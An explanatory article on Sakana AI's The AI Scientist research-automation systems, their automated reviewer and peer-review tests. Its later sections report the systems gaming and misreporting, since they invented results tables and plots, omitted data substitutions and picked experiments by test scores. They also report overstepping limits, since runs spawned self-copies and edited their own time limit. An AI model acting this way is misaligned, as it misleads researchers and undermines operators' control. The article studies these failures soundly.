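# Sakana AI's "The AI Scientist" and the aim of fully automated research

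## What The AI Scientist is and how it works

The AI Scientist is a series of computer systems that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released the first in August 2024 with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Each system consists of ordinary software that controls language models. These are AI models trained to continue text, and they can also write code and judge documents. The software prompts a model to propose research ideas and write programs to test them. It then runs the programs and returns the results to the model, which writes the paper. Machine learning suits this kind of automation because its experiments usually take place entirely on a computer.

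Four publications describe the work. *The AI Scientist* (2024), by Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Robert Tjarko Lange, Jakob Foerster, Jeff Clune and David Ha, presented the original system, now known as AI Scientist-v1. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, April 2025) presented a version designed to write its own starting code. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues), published in *Nature* on 25 March 2026, describes the two systems as the "template-based" and "template-free" versions. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues released a successor in *The Agentic Scientist* (October 2026). It was built entirely at Sakana AI, and its code is named AI-Scientist-v3.

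### The aims of 2024

Lu and colleagues put the cost of turning an idea into a full paper at less than $15, and they described a process that could in principle run indefinitely. Each finished paper would go into an archive with its review, and later ideas would build on the archive, much as human scientists build on one another's publications.

Almost all of the cost was fees for using the language models, since the experiments were tiny. The cost per paper also varied by model. According to the totals that Lu and colleagues report, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 83 papers for about $750, or $9 each. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced 45 for about $900, or $20 each, partly because it often wrote documents that the typesetting software rejected.

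Programs to automate discovery date back decades. DENDRAL, which Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum described in the 1970s, worked out chemical structures, and Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician of 1977 tried to form mathematical theories. Such programs each worked in a single domain, and people had defined in advance what they could find. AI Scientist-v1 also borrows from research on open-ended search, in which a program keeps a varied collection of intermediate results and branches out from them instead of pursuing a single fixed goal.

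Unlike earlier discovery programs, The AI Scientist writes papers. Lu and colleagues wanted it to do so because people can read a paper and learn from it, and conferences already have a procedure for judging one.

In its 2024 announcement, Sakana AI hoped that AI systems would eventually do the research, referee it and run entire conferences, with human scientists moving "up the food chain" rather than disappearing. The company also wanted to use the process for self-improving AI research, and has since set up a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab to pursue this. By the time of the *Nature* paper, Sakana AI was writing about curing all diseases and exploring the stars, provided that developers proceed safely.

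Lu and colleagues were more careful in describing the system they had built. They advised against taking the content of its papers at face value and suggested treating the papers as hints of ideas worth following up. They also left open whether such a system could ever come up with something as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

### AI Scientist-v1, from template to review

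AI Scientist-v1 starts from a template that people supply. The template contains code that trains a simple model within minutes, a script that plots the results, and the skeleton of a conference paper with its style files and section headings. Lu and colleagues prepared three templates. The first trains a small language model on text such as Shakespeare's works. The second is for studying "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The third trains diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic samples by gradually removing the noise. Diffusion models are best known for generating images, but this template uses points on a plane, arranged in shapes such as two crescent moons or a dinosaur, to keep the experiments small.

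Lu and colleagues examine one generated paper, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", in detail. The AI Scientist produced it from the diffusion template, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model.

People start The AI Scientist with one or two simple ideas, such as changing the learning rate. The software then repeatedly shows the language model all the ideas so far and asks for a new one, until the run has added about fifty. Each idea has a title, a plan of experiments, and the model's own scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The model revises each idea over several rounds. It then searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of academic papers, for up to ten rounds and discards any idea too close to published work.

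The dual-scale idea came up in the sixth round. The template uses a single network, the denoiser, to remove noise. Claude proposed giving it two parallel branches: a "global" branch would take the original input and capture the overall shape, while a "local" branch would take an upscaled version and capture detail. Another small network would set the balance between the branches at each denoising step. Claude scored the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 each for feasibility and novelty, and labelled it novel after the literature search. These scores are weak evidence of quality, because language models tend to overrate ideas in this way, as Lu and colleagues observe.

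The archive was designed to include reviews of finished papers, but to save time, Lu and colleagues generated the ideas without waiting for those reviews. A later idea could therefore draw on earlier ideas but not on how they had turned out. They noticed no fall in average review scores when they did this, which suggests that the feedback would have added little at that stage. Still, the reported runs did not demonstrate the cumulative research that the 2024 paper proposed.

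Aider, an open-source coding assistant that works through a language model, then plans up to five experiments and edits the template's code for each in turn. The software runs the edited program, with a limit of two hours per experiment, according to Lu and colleagues in *Nature*. In some runs the model tried to rewrite this limit. If the program crashes or runs over time, the software sends the error message back to Aider, which has up to four attempts to fix the code. After each experiment, Aider writes notes in the style of a lab journal and revises the rest of the plan based on the results.

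For the dual-scale idea, Aider duplicated the denoiser, added a layer to upscale the input, and wrote the balancing network so that its two output weights always sum to one. When early results were disappointing, it refined the balancing network and tried again. It also changed the program to output these weights so it could plot how the balance between the branches shifts as the noise disappears, which the template did not do. The experiments compared the old and new versions using an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of generated points is from the true one, so lower is better. On the dinosaur dataset, the estimate fell from 0.989 to 0.862, a reduction of 12.8 per cent.

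Aider then uses the notes and figures to fill in the skeleton of the paper section by section, from introduction to conclusion, and is told to use only real results. The related work section comes last, after up to 20 rounds of searching Semantic Scholar for papers to cite. The software adds the bibliographic entries automatically, which keeps the model from inventing their details. One more pass cuts repetition, and any typesetting errors go back to Aider for correction.

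The dual-scale manuscript was 11 pages long, with a precise mathematical description of the method and a bibliography of only nine entries. Lu and colleagues found that the numbers in its main table exactly matched the experimental logs, but they also found mistakes in the code and elsewhere in the text.

The last step is the Automated Reviewer, which in this version is GPT-4o following the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It generates five reviews, each with numerical scores, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a recommendation to accept or reject. GPT-4o then merges the five into one, acting as the conference official who weighs the referees' reports. In its developers' tests, the reviewer predicted conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do. It gave the dual-scale paper an overall score of 5, compared with an average of around 6 for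 accepted NeurIPS papers, and recommended rejection. Its reasons included the simple datasets, the extra computation and the lack of a theoretical justification for splitting the network.

### AI Scientist-v2 and the tree search

Each template ties the system to one topic, so someone has to write a new one for each new area, and the ideas tend to be modifications of existing code. AI Scientist-v1 also ran its experiments in sequence, each building on the one before, which Yamada and colleagues found made the research short-sighted. They designed AI Scientist-v2 to address both problems.

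The newer system starts from a written description of a topic. Its language model writes proposals in the style of a grant application and consults Semantic Scholar while forming them, whereas the older system checked only afterwards. It then writes a first program from scratch, downloading public datasets from Hugging Face, an online repository, where it can.

A managing agent takes the experiments through four stages. The first ends once a minimal prototype runs. In the second, the system adjusts settings such as the learning rate until training is stable on at least two datasets. In the third, it carries out the main research plan, and if the experiments finish well within the time limit, the manager suggests making them more complex. In the fourth, the system runs ablations, which are experiments that remove one component of a method to see what it contributes.

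Within each stage the system conducts a tree search: it tries several versions of an experiment, keeps the most promising and branches again from those. Every version is a node in the tree, and every node goes through the same cycle:

1. The language model writes a plan and a program, and the software runs the program for at most an hour. If it crashes, the node counts as "buggy" and the cycle stops there.
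2. If it finishes, the system plots the results and gives the figures to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. A missing legend, an unclear label or a misleading plot also makes the node buggy.
3. A node that gets through both checks is "non-buggy".

The system then extends several nodes at once. It tries to repair buggy nodes, using the stored error message or criticism, and to improve non-buggy ones. A language model chooses which non-buggy nodes to improve first, based on performance, the course of training and the quality of the plots. The first stage could have up to 21 nodes and each later stage up to 12. When a stage ends, a language model picks the best node as the root of the next tree, and the system repeats that experiment with different random seeds to obtain means and standard deviations.

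Lu and colleagues show one such tree in *Nature*. The topic was shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy but misleading cue, such as the colour of a handwritten digit instead of its shape. At the root node, the system built a set of digits with misleading colours to test whether slowing the learning of certain weights would make the network more robust. At later nodes, it tuned the strength of that intervention, fixed a crash in training, and added two collections of photographs. It then ran ablations that varied details such as the length of the warm-up period.

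"Non-buggy" means only that the program ran and the vision model found no fault with the figures. Neither check shows that the code tests the hypothesis in the proposal.

AI Scientist-v2 does not use Aider. It writes the manuscript in a single pass and then revises it, while the vision model compares each figure with its caption and the passages that refer to it. A paper takes from several hours to 15 hours, the limit that Yamada and colleagues set. They submitted three papers to a workshop, a smaller event attached to a conference, at ICLR 2025, and one scored high enough for acceptance. For these papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) wrote the code, GPT-4o gave feedback on results and figures, and OpenAI's o1 revised the text. The methods section in *Nature* lists newer models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were not used for the submission. People chose which ideas to pursue and which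 finished manuscripts to submit, but they did not edit the code or the text.

### The Agentic Scientist

By 2026, coding agents were widely available. These are programs in which a language model works through a task by editing files, running commands and reading the output. Lange and colleagues use existing agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and focus on organising and checking the agents' work. In their view, the earlier systems checked too loosely whether the code implemented the idea, which could lead to weak validation and to overfitting, where a result holds only on the data that guided the search.

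A project begins with a task specification, which researchers either write or have an agent draft from a short brief. It contains a starting program and a test that scores candidate programs during the search. It may also contain a final test, which the system runs on the winning program only after the search. When an agent drafts the specification, a checking agent confirms that the two tests are independent and use different data. This separation matters because a program selected over dozens of rounds using one test may do well only on that test.

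Several agents then search in parallel, each inside a container, a type of sandbox that closes a program off from the rest of the computer. They share their conclusions at the end of each cycle. A cycle involves two agents with different jobs:

- An ideation agent reads the record of earlier attempts but may not run anything. It has to produce a written contract consisting of a title, a falsifiable hypothesis, an ordered plan and a list of criteria, called rubrics, that a proper test of the hypothesis must meet.
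- An execution agent writes and runs variants of the program within a fixed budget, and collects evidence on each rubric as well as a score.

The system judges the two kinds of success separately. A variant fulfils the contract if it meets every rubric, and it replaces the current best program only if it is correct and scores higher. This differs from AI Scientist-v2, whose checks would let through a program that ran without errors but tested the wrong thing. However, an agent can still break a rule that the rubrics leave out.

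Once the search has selected a winning program, other agents design baselines and ablations, each isolating a single change, and analyse how the program behaves without altering it further. The writing agent must link each claim in the manuscript to the result that supports it. An independent agent then checks a read-only copy of the files for numbers, comparisons or conclusions that go beyond the evidence, and the writing agent must revise until the checks pass or the repair loop ends.

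Researchers can let the system work alone or direct it while it works. In one autonomous project, Lange and colleagues gave it the source text and code of Doc-to-LoRA, a method for turning a document into small adjustments to a language model's weights, so that the model can answer questions about the document without having the document in its input. With long documents, the adjustments from different passages interfered with one another. Running on Claude for 40 cycles, the system found a way to select among the adjustments according to the question. Together with two smaller changes, this raised accuracy to 98.0 per cent on a synthetic test of retrieving facts hidden in long texts, where redesigning the network or its training had achieved at most 51.7 per cent. Lange and colleagues leave to future work whether the method helps with other tasks.

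Humans directed much more of the work on a paper accepted as a talk at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. The researchers chose the subject, Error Diffusion, which trains neural networks without the standard method, backpropagation. They also wrote the initial rubrics, including one that prohibited the agents from introducing backpropagation in a hidden form. A development version of the system proposed the experiments, ran them and drafted the text. Before submission, the researchers checked the code, results and references and toned down claims that the evidence did not support. They added words equal to 17.5 per cent of the draft's length and deleted 10.7 per cent of its words.

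Even the autonomous mode relies on people at the start. The drafting agent can handle simple tasks, but on larger ones it may fail to produce a starting program and tests that work together. Lange and colleagues prepared by hand all five tasks they used to compare different models and agents.

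## How its papers fared with automated and human reviewers

The AI Scientist can produce papers faster than people can referee them, so its developers judge most of them with the Automated Reviewer. They have put only four papers through human peer review, three by AI Scientist-v2 and one that researchers wrote with The Agentic Scientist.

### The Automated Reviewer and its error rates

In the version Lu and colleagues describe in *Nature*, the automated reviewer uses OpenAI's o4-mini instead of GPT-4o but still merges five reviews into one verdict. Lu and colleagues tested these verdicts against the decisions of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances.

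Raw accuracy is misleading here because conferences reject most papers. On the ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, a reviewer that rejected everything would be right 65 per cent of the time, as often as the Automated Reviewer. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that a reviewer classifies correctly, so random guessing scores about 50 per cent. The score depends on two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of the conference's rejected papers that the reviewer would have accepted, and the false negative rate is the share of its accepted papers that the reviewer would have rejected.

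| Reviewer | Papers | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees | NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer (GPT-4o) | ICLR 2022 | 65% | 31% | 39% |
| Automated Reviewer (o4-mini) | ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer (o4-mini) | ICLR 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The GPT-4o figures come from the first test, which Lu and colleagues ran on 500 papers in 2024. They noted a weakness in it: the rejected papers were the original submissions, while the accepted ones were the final, revised copies, so the model may have been responding partly to polish. The papers may also have been in its training data. The later test addressed this second problem by including papers from 2025, after o4-mini's training data ended. Balanced accuracy was three points lower on these than on the older papers, a difference within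 the margins of error.

Sakana AI announced that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance". Its balanced accuracy does match that of human committees, but it tends to make the opposite mistake. Human committees mostly erred by rejecting papers that another committee accepted, whereas the Automated Reviewer mostly errs by accepting weak papers. On the 2025 papers, its two error rates are the human rates swapped, which is why the averages match.

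Suppose that 32 of 100 submissions merit acceptance, in line with the main ICLR conference's 2025 acceptance rate. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 27 of those 32 and about 35 of the other 68, so more than half of its roughly 62 acceptances would be wrong. At the human error rates, a committee would accept about 27 papers, about 12 of them wrongly, and reject about 17 that merited acceptance.

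Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer had a higher F1 score than human reviewers on the 2025 papers, 0.67 to 0.49. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are correct with the share of good papers it accepts. The measure favours lenient reviewers. ICLR had accepted 44 per cent of the papers in the 2025 sample, so a reviewer that accepted every one would score about 0.61.

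The comparison with humans is also inexact. The human figures come from an experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two independent committees, so they measure how well one committee's decisions predict another's. The Automated Reviewer was predicting ICLR's decisions on different papers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this but see no alternative, since ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that releases all its decisions and the NeurIPS 2021 experiment is the only modern one of its kind.

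### Scores by model and compute

AI Scientist-v1's papers scored poorly even with this reviewer. Lu and colleagues ran four language models on each of the three templates, and average scores ranged from 2.00, for Llama 3.1 405B on grokking, to 4.05, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on language modelling. Papers accepted at NeurIPS average around 6. Only one of the twelve combinations, Claude on the diffusion template, produced a paper that reached 6. The 2024 claim that the system could write papers above the acceptance threshold of a top conference was based on that maximum score.

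In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues plot the scores against the release dates of the models that wrote the papers, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5. Papers by newer models score higher, and release date accounts for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). The Automated Reviewer rates papers from the most recent models as close to borderline for a workshop. The average score also rose as the tree search grew towards 30 nodes, which let AI Scientist-v2 run more experiments, but it stayed between roughly 3.2 and 4.0.

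Sakana AI called the trend across models "a clear scaling law". In machine learning, that term usually means a formula that predicts performance from a measured quantity such as computing power or training data. The plot uses the models' release dates instead, and each point averages only three or six papers.

The larger problem is that every score comes from the developers' own automated reviewer. Lu and colleagues validated it on papers written by people, then applied it to papers written by language models. A newer model may write more convincing prose without doing better science, and the reviewer can miss serious faults. In 2024 it gave a 5, one of the higher scores, to a paper on imitating several writing styles, although the labels used to train the styles appeared to be random. It also gave a 5 to a paper with no related work section.

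There is some evidence that the reviewer's scores are related to actual research performance. Lange and colleagues ran The Agentic Scientist 70 times across five tasks where a program measures the result, and compared each result with the reviewer's score for the resulting paper. After ranking the runs within each task, they found a correlation of 0.44. Performance and score rose together on four tasks but showed little connection on the fifth. That correlation leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained, and Lange and colleagues treat the score only as a proxy for how good a paper looks to a reviewer. The upward trend in scores therefore probably reflects more than style, but the scores cannot measure how much the science has improved.

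Other AI reviewers have been much harsher. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, gave 15 research proposals to four automated systems, including AI Scientist-v1 and v2. The proposals came from a fifth system, FARS, whose own papers served as the benchmark. Three language models then graded all 75 papers from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 gave every paper from both Sakana systems a 1, the lowest mark. GPT-5.4 gave v1 an average of 1.87 and v2 an average of 1.67.

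The set-up was unfavourable to the Sakana systems. Both ran on GPT-4o, by then an old model, and Ravideshik and Kejriwal had a language model merge three papers into one before grading. They used no human reviewers, so nobody knows which grades were right. Ravideshik and Kejriwal take the 0.91 correlation between Gemini's and Claude's rankings as validation, but these two models gave almost every paper outside FARS a 1, so their rankings agree largely because both scored FARS higher. GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with theirs at only about 0.32, so how good an AI-written paper appears depends heavily on which model grades it.

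### The ICLR workshop experiment

For a test with human referees, the developers chose an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. They got consent from the ICLR leadership and the workshop's organisers, and ethics approval from the University of British Columbia. They agreed beforehand to withdraw any paper that was accepted, to avoid setting a precedent before researchers had decided how to treat such work.

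People filtered the output at several points, as Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe. AI Scientist-v2 first produced about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme. The team then changed the prompt to ask for applications in areas such as agriculture and finance, which yielded about twenty more. They picked three of these forty or so ideas. The system ran each one several times from different random starting points, and the team read the finished manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea. They checked, among other things, that the code implemented the idea correctly. For one paper, on recognising crop pests, they downloaded the dataset by hand.

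The workshop received 43 submissions, including these three. Reviewers knew that some papers might be AI-generated but not which, and they could decline to review such papers. (Yamada and colleagues also write, in one passage, that reviewers learned of the experiment only afterwards, but the account in *Nature* confirms the advance notice.)

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which placed it in the top 45 per cent of submissions. The organisers said that they would very likely have accepted it, but it was withdrawn before the final decision. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance. A paper on mislabelled training data received a 3 in both of its published reviews, and one reviewer called it unfinished because it had question marks in place of references. The pest paper received 3, 7 and 4.

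The successful paper was about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system trained a small network to work out sums such as "3+5", reading one character at a time. It added a penalty for large changes in the network's internal representation from one character to the next, which was meant to help with unfamiliar sums. The penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes made the results worse. This was the kind of negative result the workshop's organisers wanted.

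Yamada and colleagues then examined the paper and its code. They regenerated the data ten times and found that, on average, about 57 per cent of the test set overlapped with the training set. This is a serious flaw in a study of generalisation, because a network can recall the answers to sums it saw in training. The paper also suggested that the penalty acted on the network's hidden states, which carry information forward from earlier characters, but the code applied it to the embeddings, which represent the individual characters. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 found the idea of constraining the hidden states interesting, though the code did not do this.

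One caption also misdescribed its graph, and the text described two networks as performing equally well when the figure showed one clearly ahead. That network had scored 100 per cent, but its accuracy fell to 56 per cent when the team replaced the numbers 1 to 9 with 10 to 19.

The team still considered the paper good enough for the workshop, and gave it 5 out of 10 by workshop standards and 4 by main conference standards. They gave the other two papers 3 and 2, and concluded that none of the three belonged at the main conference.

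### What passing peer review meant

Press coverage was guarded when Sakana AI announced the result in March 2025. TechCrunch's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review* described the claim as not necessarily untrue but needing caveats. R&D World (2025) added a note to its coverage that another company, Autoscience, had already announced that ICLR workshops had accepted papers by its agent Carl. Yamada and colleagues distinguish their system from Carl, which they class among systems with varying degrees of human oversight.

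The workshop's standard was also fairly low. It accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so about two out of three average papers would have been accepted. One of The AI Scientist's three papers was accepted, after people had selected the most promising ideas and manuscripts.

Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. Lu and colleagues add that without it, the system would have produced the same papers along with others, at a higher total cost. This is a fair defence of the claim that the system wrote the paper, since people chose among its outputs without rewriting them. However, the developers do not report how many manuscripts they discarded, so it is unclear how often the system succeeds. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, and left the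 success rate to future work.

One success with three referees is also a noisy measurement. One of the reviewers who gave the paper a 6 reported low confidence, which the workshop defines as meaning that the reviewer quite likely missed central parts of the paper. The referee who gave the pest paper a 7 disagreed sharply with the other two referees and with the developers. The experiment shows that AI Scientist-v2 could, with selection, write a paper that passed for acceptable workshop research, and that referees can approve such a paper without noticing that its code doesn't match the description in the text.

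### The ALIFE 2026 paper

The paper on Error Diffusion went further, to a talk at the main ALIFE 2026 conference, but people did much more of the work. They set its direction at the start, moved the method from image recognition to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and prepared the simulated environments. The three referees recommended a strong accept, a weak reject and a weak accept. The referee who recommended a weak reject found the connection to neuroscience interesting but doubted that the paper suited the venue, and asked for clearer notation and technical details.

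The researchers revised the system's draft before the referees saw it. According to Lange and colleagues, the original claimed that networks trained with the new method "significantly" outperformed those trained with backpropagation on reinforcement learning tasks. The researchers added statistical analyses, found the results comparable and changed the claim to "on par". They also removed several references that did not support the claims they were cited for and added important ones the system had missed, including the original work on Error Diffusion.

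Edits after acceptance added words equal to 32.8 per cent of the submitted text, roughly double the proportion added before submission, and removed 15.6 per cent. Lange and colleagues describe these changes as clarifications, although some added new experimental results. They present the paper as the work of human researchers using a tool. Its acceptance is evidence that the system can contribute to publishable research when experts check its output, a different achievement from that of the workshop paper.

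### Cheap papers and the burden on referees

Even weak papers take up referees' time. Ravideshik and Kejriwal found that each AI Scientist-v2 paper cost $26 and took 88 minutes to produce. At that rate, one copy of the system could produce 43 papers, as many as were submitted to the workshop, in under three days for about $1,100. Lu and colleagues warned in 2024 that automated submissions could overwhelm peer review. Jevin West, who studies how science works, called the system in the *Nature* paper a remarkable technological achievement but feared that journals would fill up with papers of modest originality, according to Briefly's *How to build an AI Scientist*, a summary of a news report.

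An automated review cost only 25 to 50 cents in the 2024 version, but the Automated Reviewer would make a poor filter. It wrongly accepts more papers as the share of weak submissions grows. If only 10 of 100 papers deserved acceptance, it would accept about 55 at its 2025 error rates, 47 of them by mistake. Lu and colleagues also warned that widespread use of the tool could lower the quality of reviews and introduce new biases.

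They proposed that authors and referees label any paper or review that is substantially AI-generated. Sakana AI watermarks all the papers its systems produce and recommends that others do the same. These marks depend on the honesty of whoever submits the paper, because the code is public and anyone can change it. One misuse that Yamada and colleagues mention is padding a list of publications, and people who do this have a strong reason to remove the marks.

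The timing of disclosure is also unsettled. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* called for norms on when and how authors should declare AI-generated work. Yamada and colleagues favour transparency but ask whether referees should first judge a paper on its merits, since a label might prejudice them. The ICLR workshop compromised by telling referees that the pool included AI-generated papers but not which ones they were. It could do this only because the developers had told the organisers in advance.

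## What the code and logs showed: faulty science and runs that exceeded their limits

Readers of a paper cannot see the experiments its author left out, or check whether the program did what the text describes. With The AI Scientist, people can make these checks because the system keeps copies of the programs it runs. Yamada and colleagues used them to find the overlap between training and test data in the workshop paper, after its referees had missed it.

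Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs and code help in detecting faults in AI-generated research. For each of four kinds of fault, they collected 200 examples from AI Scientist-v2 and a similar system called Agent Laboratory. Half the examples had the fault, which the researchers had sometimes inserted by hand, and half did not. A language model given only the paper was right about whether the fault was present 51 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code it was right 74 per cent of the time, though it still raised false alarms on 30 per cent of the examples without the fault. The researchers want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

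### Faults the developers found

Lu and colleagues found an error in the code behind the dual-scale paper described earlier. The code was meant to upscale the input to the "local" branch. It expanded each data point from two numbers to four but then passed on only the first two, so the upscaling had no real effect. The new network did perform better on some datasets, but probably not for the reason given in the paper. Lu and colleagues suspect it worked as a "mixture of experts", in which parts of a network learn to specialise. The Automated Reviewer asked for more detail about the upscaling but did not find the error.

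The paper's text also contained mistakes. The system had no way of knowing which graphics chip was used, and the paper named the wrong one. The paper also described a rise in error on the two-moons dataset, from 0.090 to 0.093, as a "3.3% improvement".

Some other papers had worse faults. An early version of the writing instructions required every paper to include ablations. When the system had not run any, it sometimes invented a whole table of results, so Lu and colleagues told it to include only results it had directly observed. One of the ten papers they showcased also contained an invented plot.

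In the language-modelling template, a small network learns to predict each character from the text before it. A few of the system's ideas got misleadingly good scores by leaking information about later characters into the prediction, which gave the network part of the answer.

Many ideas never produced results. Lu and colleagues report that the system completed experiments for 69 of the 136 ideas that passed the novelty check when it used GPT-4o, and for 83 of 146 when it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

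### An independent test of AI Scientist-v1

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) used the system, with GPT-4o as its language model, to look for ways to make recommender programs use less energy. They wrote their own template, which trains a simple film recommender on a small dataset. They supplied two ideas, and the system added ten.

Five of the twelve experiments (42 per cent) failed because of coding errors. The failure rate in the developers' own GPT-4o runs was similar, at 49 per cent, so the system seems to have worked about as well for outside users.

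The system labelled all twelve ideas novel, including well-known techniques such as micro-batching, which processes training data in small groups. It also labelled "e-fold cross-validation" novel, one of the two ideas that Beel and colleagues had supplied. Members of the team had already published papers on it under that name, but the generated paper cited none of them.

The e-fold experiment was also faulty. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will perform by training it several times, each time holding back a different part of the data. The e-fold version is meant to save energy by using fewer repetitions. The system planned to compare two, three, four and five repetitions, but its code always used two. The system also did not rerun the standard method for comparison, yet its results made e-fold look superior. Beel and colleagues say this is impossible because the method can only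 save energy.

The seven completed papers cited a median of five sources, and only five of their 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Four papers contained incorrect or invented numbers. One paper described its algorithm as energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, even though memory use had risen.

Even so, Beel and colleagues called the system a significant leap forward. They compared its papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but each one cost only $6 in model fees, and they considered Sakana AI's figure of about $15 realistic for more complex work. Each paper took about 3.5 hours of human labour, not counting installation, while they estimated that an experienced researcher would need 10 to 20 hours to produce something similar. They expected later systems to overcome the technical problems. Their test covered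 one dataset, one template and one language model, so the exact failure rates may not apply elsewhere.

### Unacknowledged borrowing

A faulty novelty check can also let through other people's ideas without credit. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research was plagiarised and to look for the sources. The 50 documents included the ten showcased papers from AI Scientist-v1. The experts gave two of these the highest similarity score, meaning that the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step. A third got the next score down, for borrowing a significant part of its method from two or three papers. The source papers' authors confirmed all three ratings.

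One of the two was "DualDiff", which combines two networks to remove noise from data. Gupta and Pruthi matched it to a paper called "Switch Diffusion Transformer". Both use the same mechanism to weight the networks' contributions and add a similar term to the training objective. The system did not cite the earlier paper, despite its literature search.

The instructions encouraged the experts to find matches, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more. The published ratings include these corrections. A close match shows that an idea was not new, but not whether the model copied it or arrived at it independently.

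The search is probably the weak point. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers, then tested whether language models could detect the copying. GPT-4o recognised 89 per cent of the copies when given the original, but only 68.5 per cent when it had to find the original through Semantic Scholar. AI Scientist-v1 checks novelty with the same kind of search.

The system's paper with the invented plot, which was about grokking, also contained a worthwhile idea. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour, reports that researchers later published effectively the same idea in a paper that went deeper and was better executed.

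### Controlled tests of AI Scientist-v2

Luo and colleagues also tested AI Scientist-v2 for faulty research practices. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the language model could not have seen the answers during training. They replaced the original coding model, which was no longer available, with OpenAI's o3-mini.

In one test, researchers gave the system a choice of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. When they included the best previous score on each, 47 per cent of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18 per cent when they left the scores out. Easy datasets can make a new method look stronger than it is.

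Next, they looked for cheating with test data. They gave 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples wrong labels, so that a method that had not seen those labels should score no higher than about 80 or 70 per cent. The system never looked at the test labels. But in five of 20 runs it used only part of the data or made up its own, and the papers sometimes failed to mention this. Three of those five runs reported perfect accuracy.

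In 16 of 40 runs, the system reported neither of the two measures of success it was supposed to use. It did not, however, pick whichever measure made its results look best.

The clearest problem was that the system chose between experiments by their test scores, which researchers normally keep out of such choices. Luo and colleagues asked the system to pick the best experiment from sets of five. When all the scores agreed, it chose the top experiment 82 per cent of the time and never the bottom one. When they reversed only the test scores, it chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores 49 per cent of the time, because that experiment now had the best test score.

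### Whether the newer systems make fewer errors

The changes in AI Scientist-v2 dealt with templates, short-sighted experiments and unreadable figures, but none of them prevents the system from choosing experiments by their test scores.

The Agentic Scientist's final test can address that problem, and its rubrics and auditing agent target faulty code and exaggerated claims. Lu and colleagues suggested an adversarial code checker in 2024.

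It is still unclear how much these changes help. Beel and colleagues tested only the first system, and Luo and colleagues tested only the second, on different tasks. Lange and colleagues compare all three systems by their features and their results in human review, but give no error rates.

Studies of other recent agents suggest that the problems persist. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 attempts by nine agents on a benchmark of open research problems. The agents accepted limited checks as proof of success, wrote down shortcomings instead of fixing them, and replaced required experiments with fewer or easier ones, even though they had detailed instructions, no time limit and up to five retries.

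In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) asked agents to tell two kinds of particle apart in a physics simulation. Most attempts used Claude Opus 4.6. In 7 of 28 attempts, the agent got a result that looked right but defended it with an explanation that its own data contradicted or that went beyond what it had tested. Two simple checks caught all seven cases, which supports the use of separate checks in The Agentic Scientist, but one check works only when the correct answer is already known.

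### The incidents of 2024

Some runs of AI Scientist-v1 also used far more time, storage or computing power than its developers intended. Lu and colleagues describe four kinds of incident:

- In one run, the language model wrote an experiment that started another copy of itself. Each copy started the next, and the number of running programs grew until a person had to intervene.
- In another, it changed the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the network being trained, after every update. The files took up nearly a terabyte.
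- When some experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to raise the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Dharna and colleagues show one edit that changed two hours to four.
- It occasionally used unfamiliar Python libraries, which are packages of code written by other people.

In 2024, Lu and colleagues wrote that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", but in 2026 Dharna and colleagues wrote that it ran code "within a controlled sandbox". Two of the developers, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, co-wrote both papers. The earlier description fits the incidents better, since a tightly controlled sandbox would have stopped the multiplying programs and limited the storage. "Controlled" may refer to the time limit, but the 2026 paper does not explain the difference.

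### Evasion or repair

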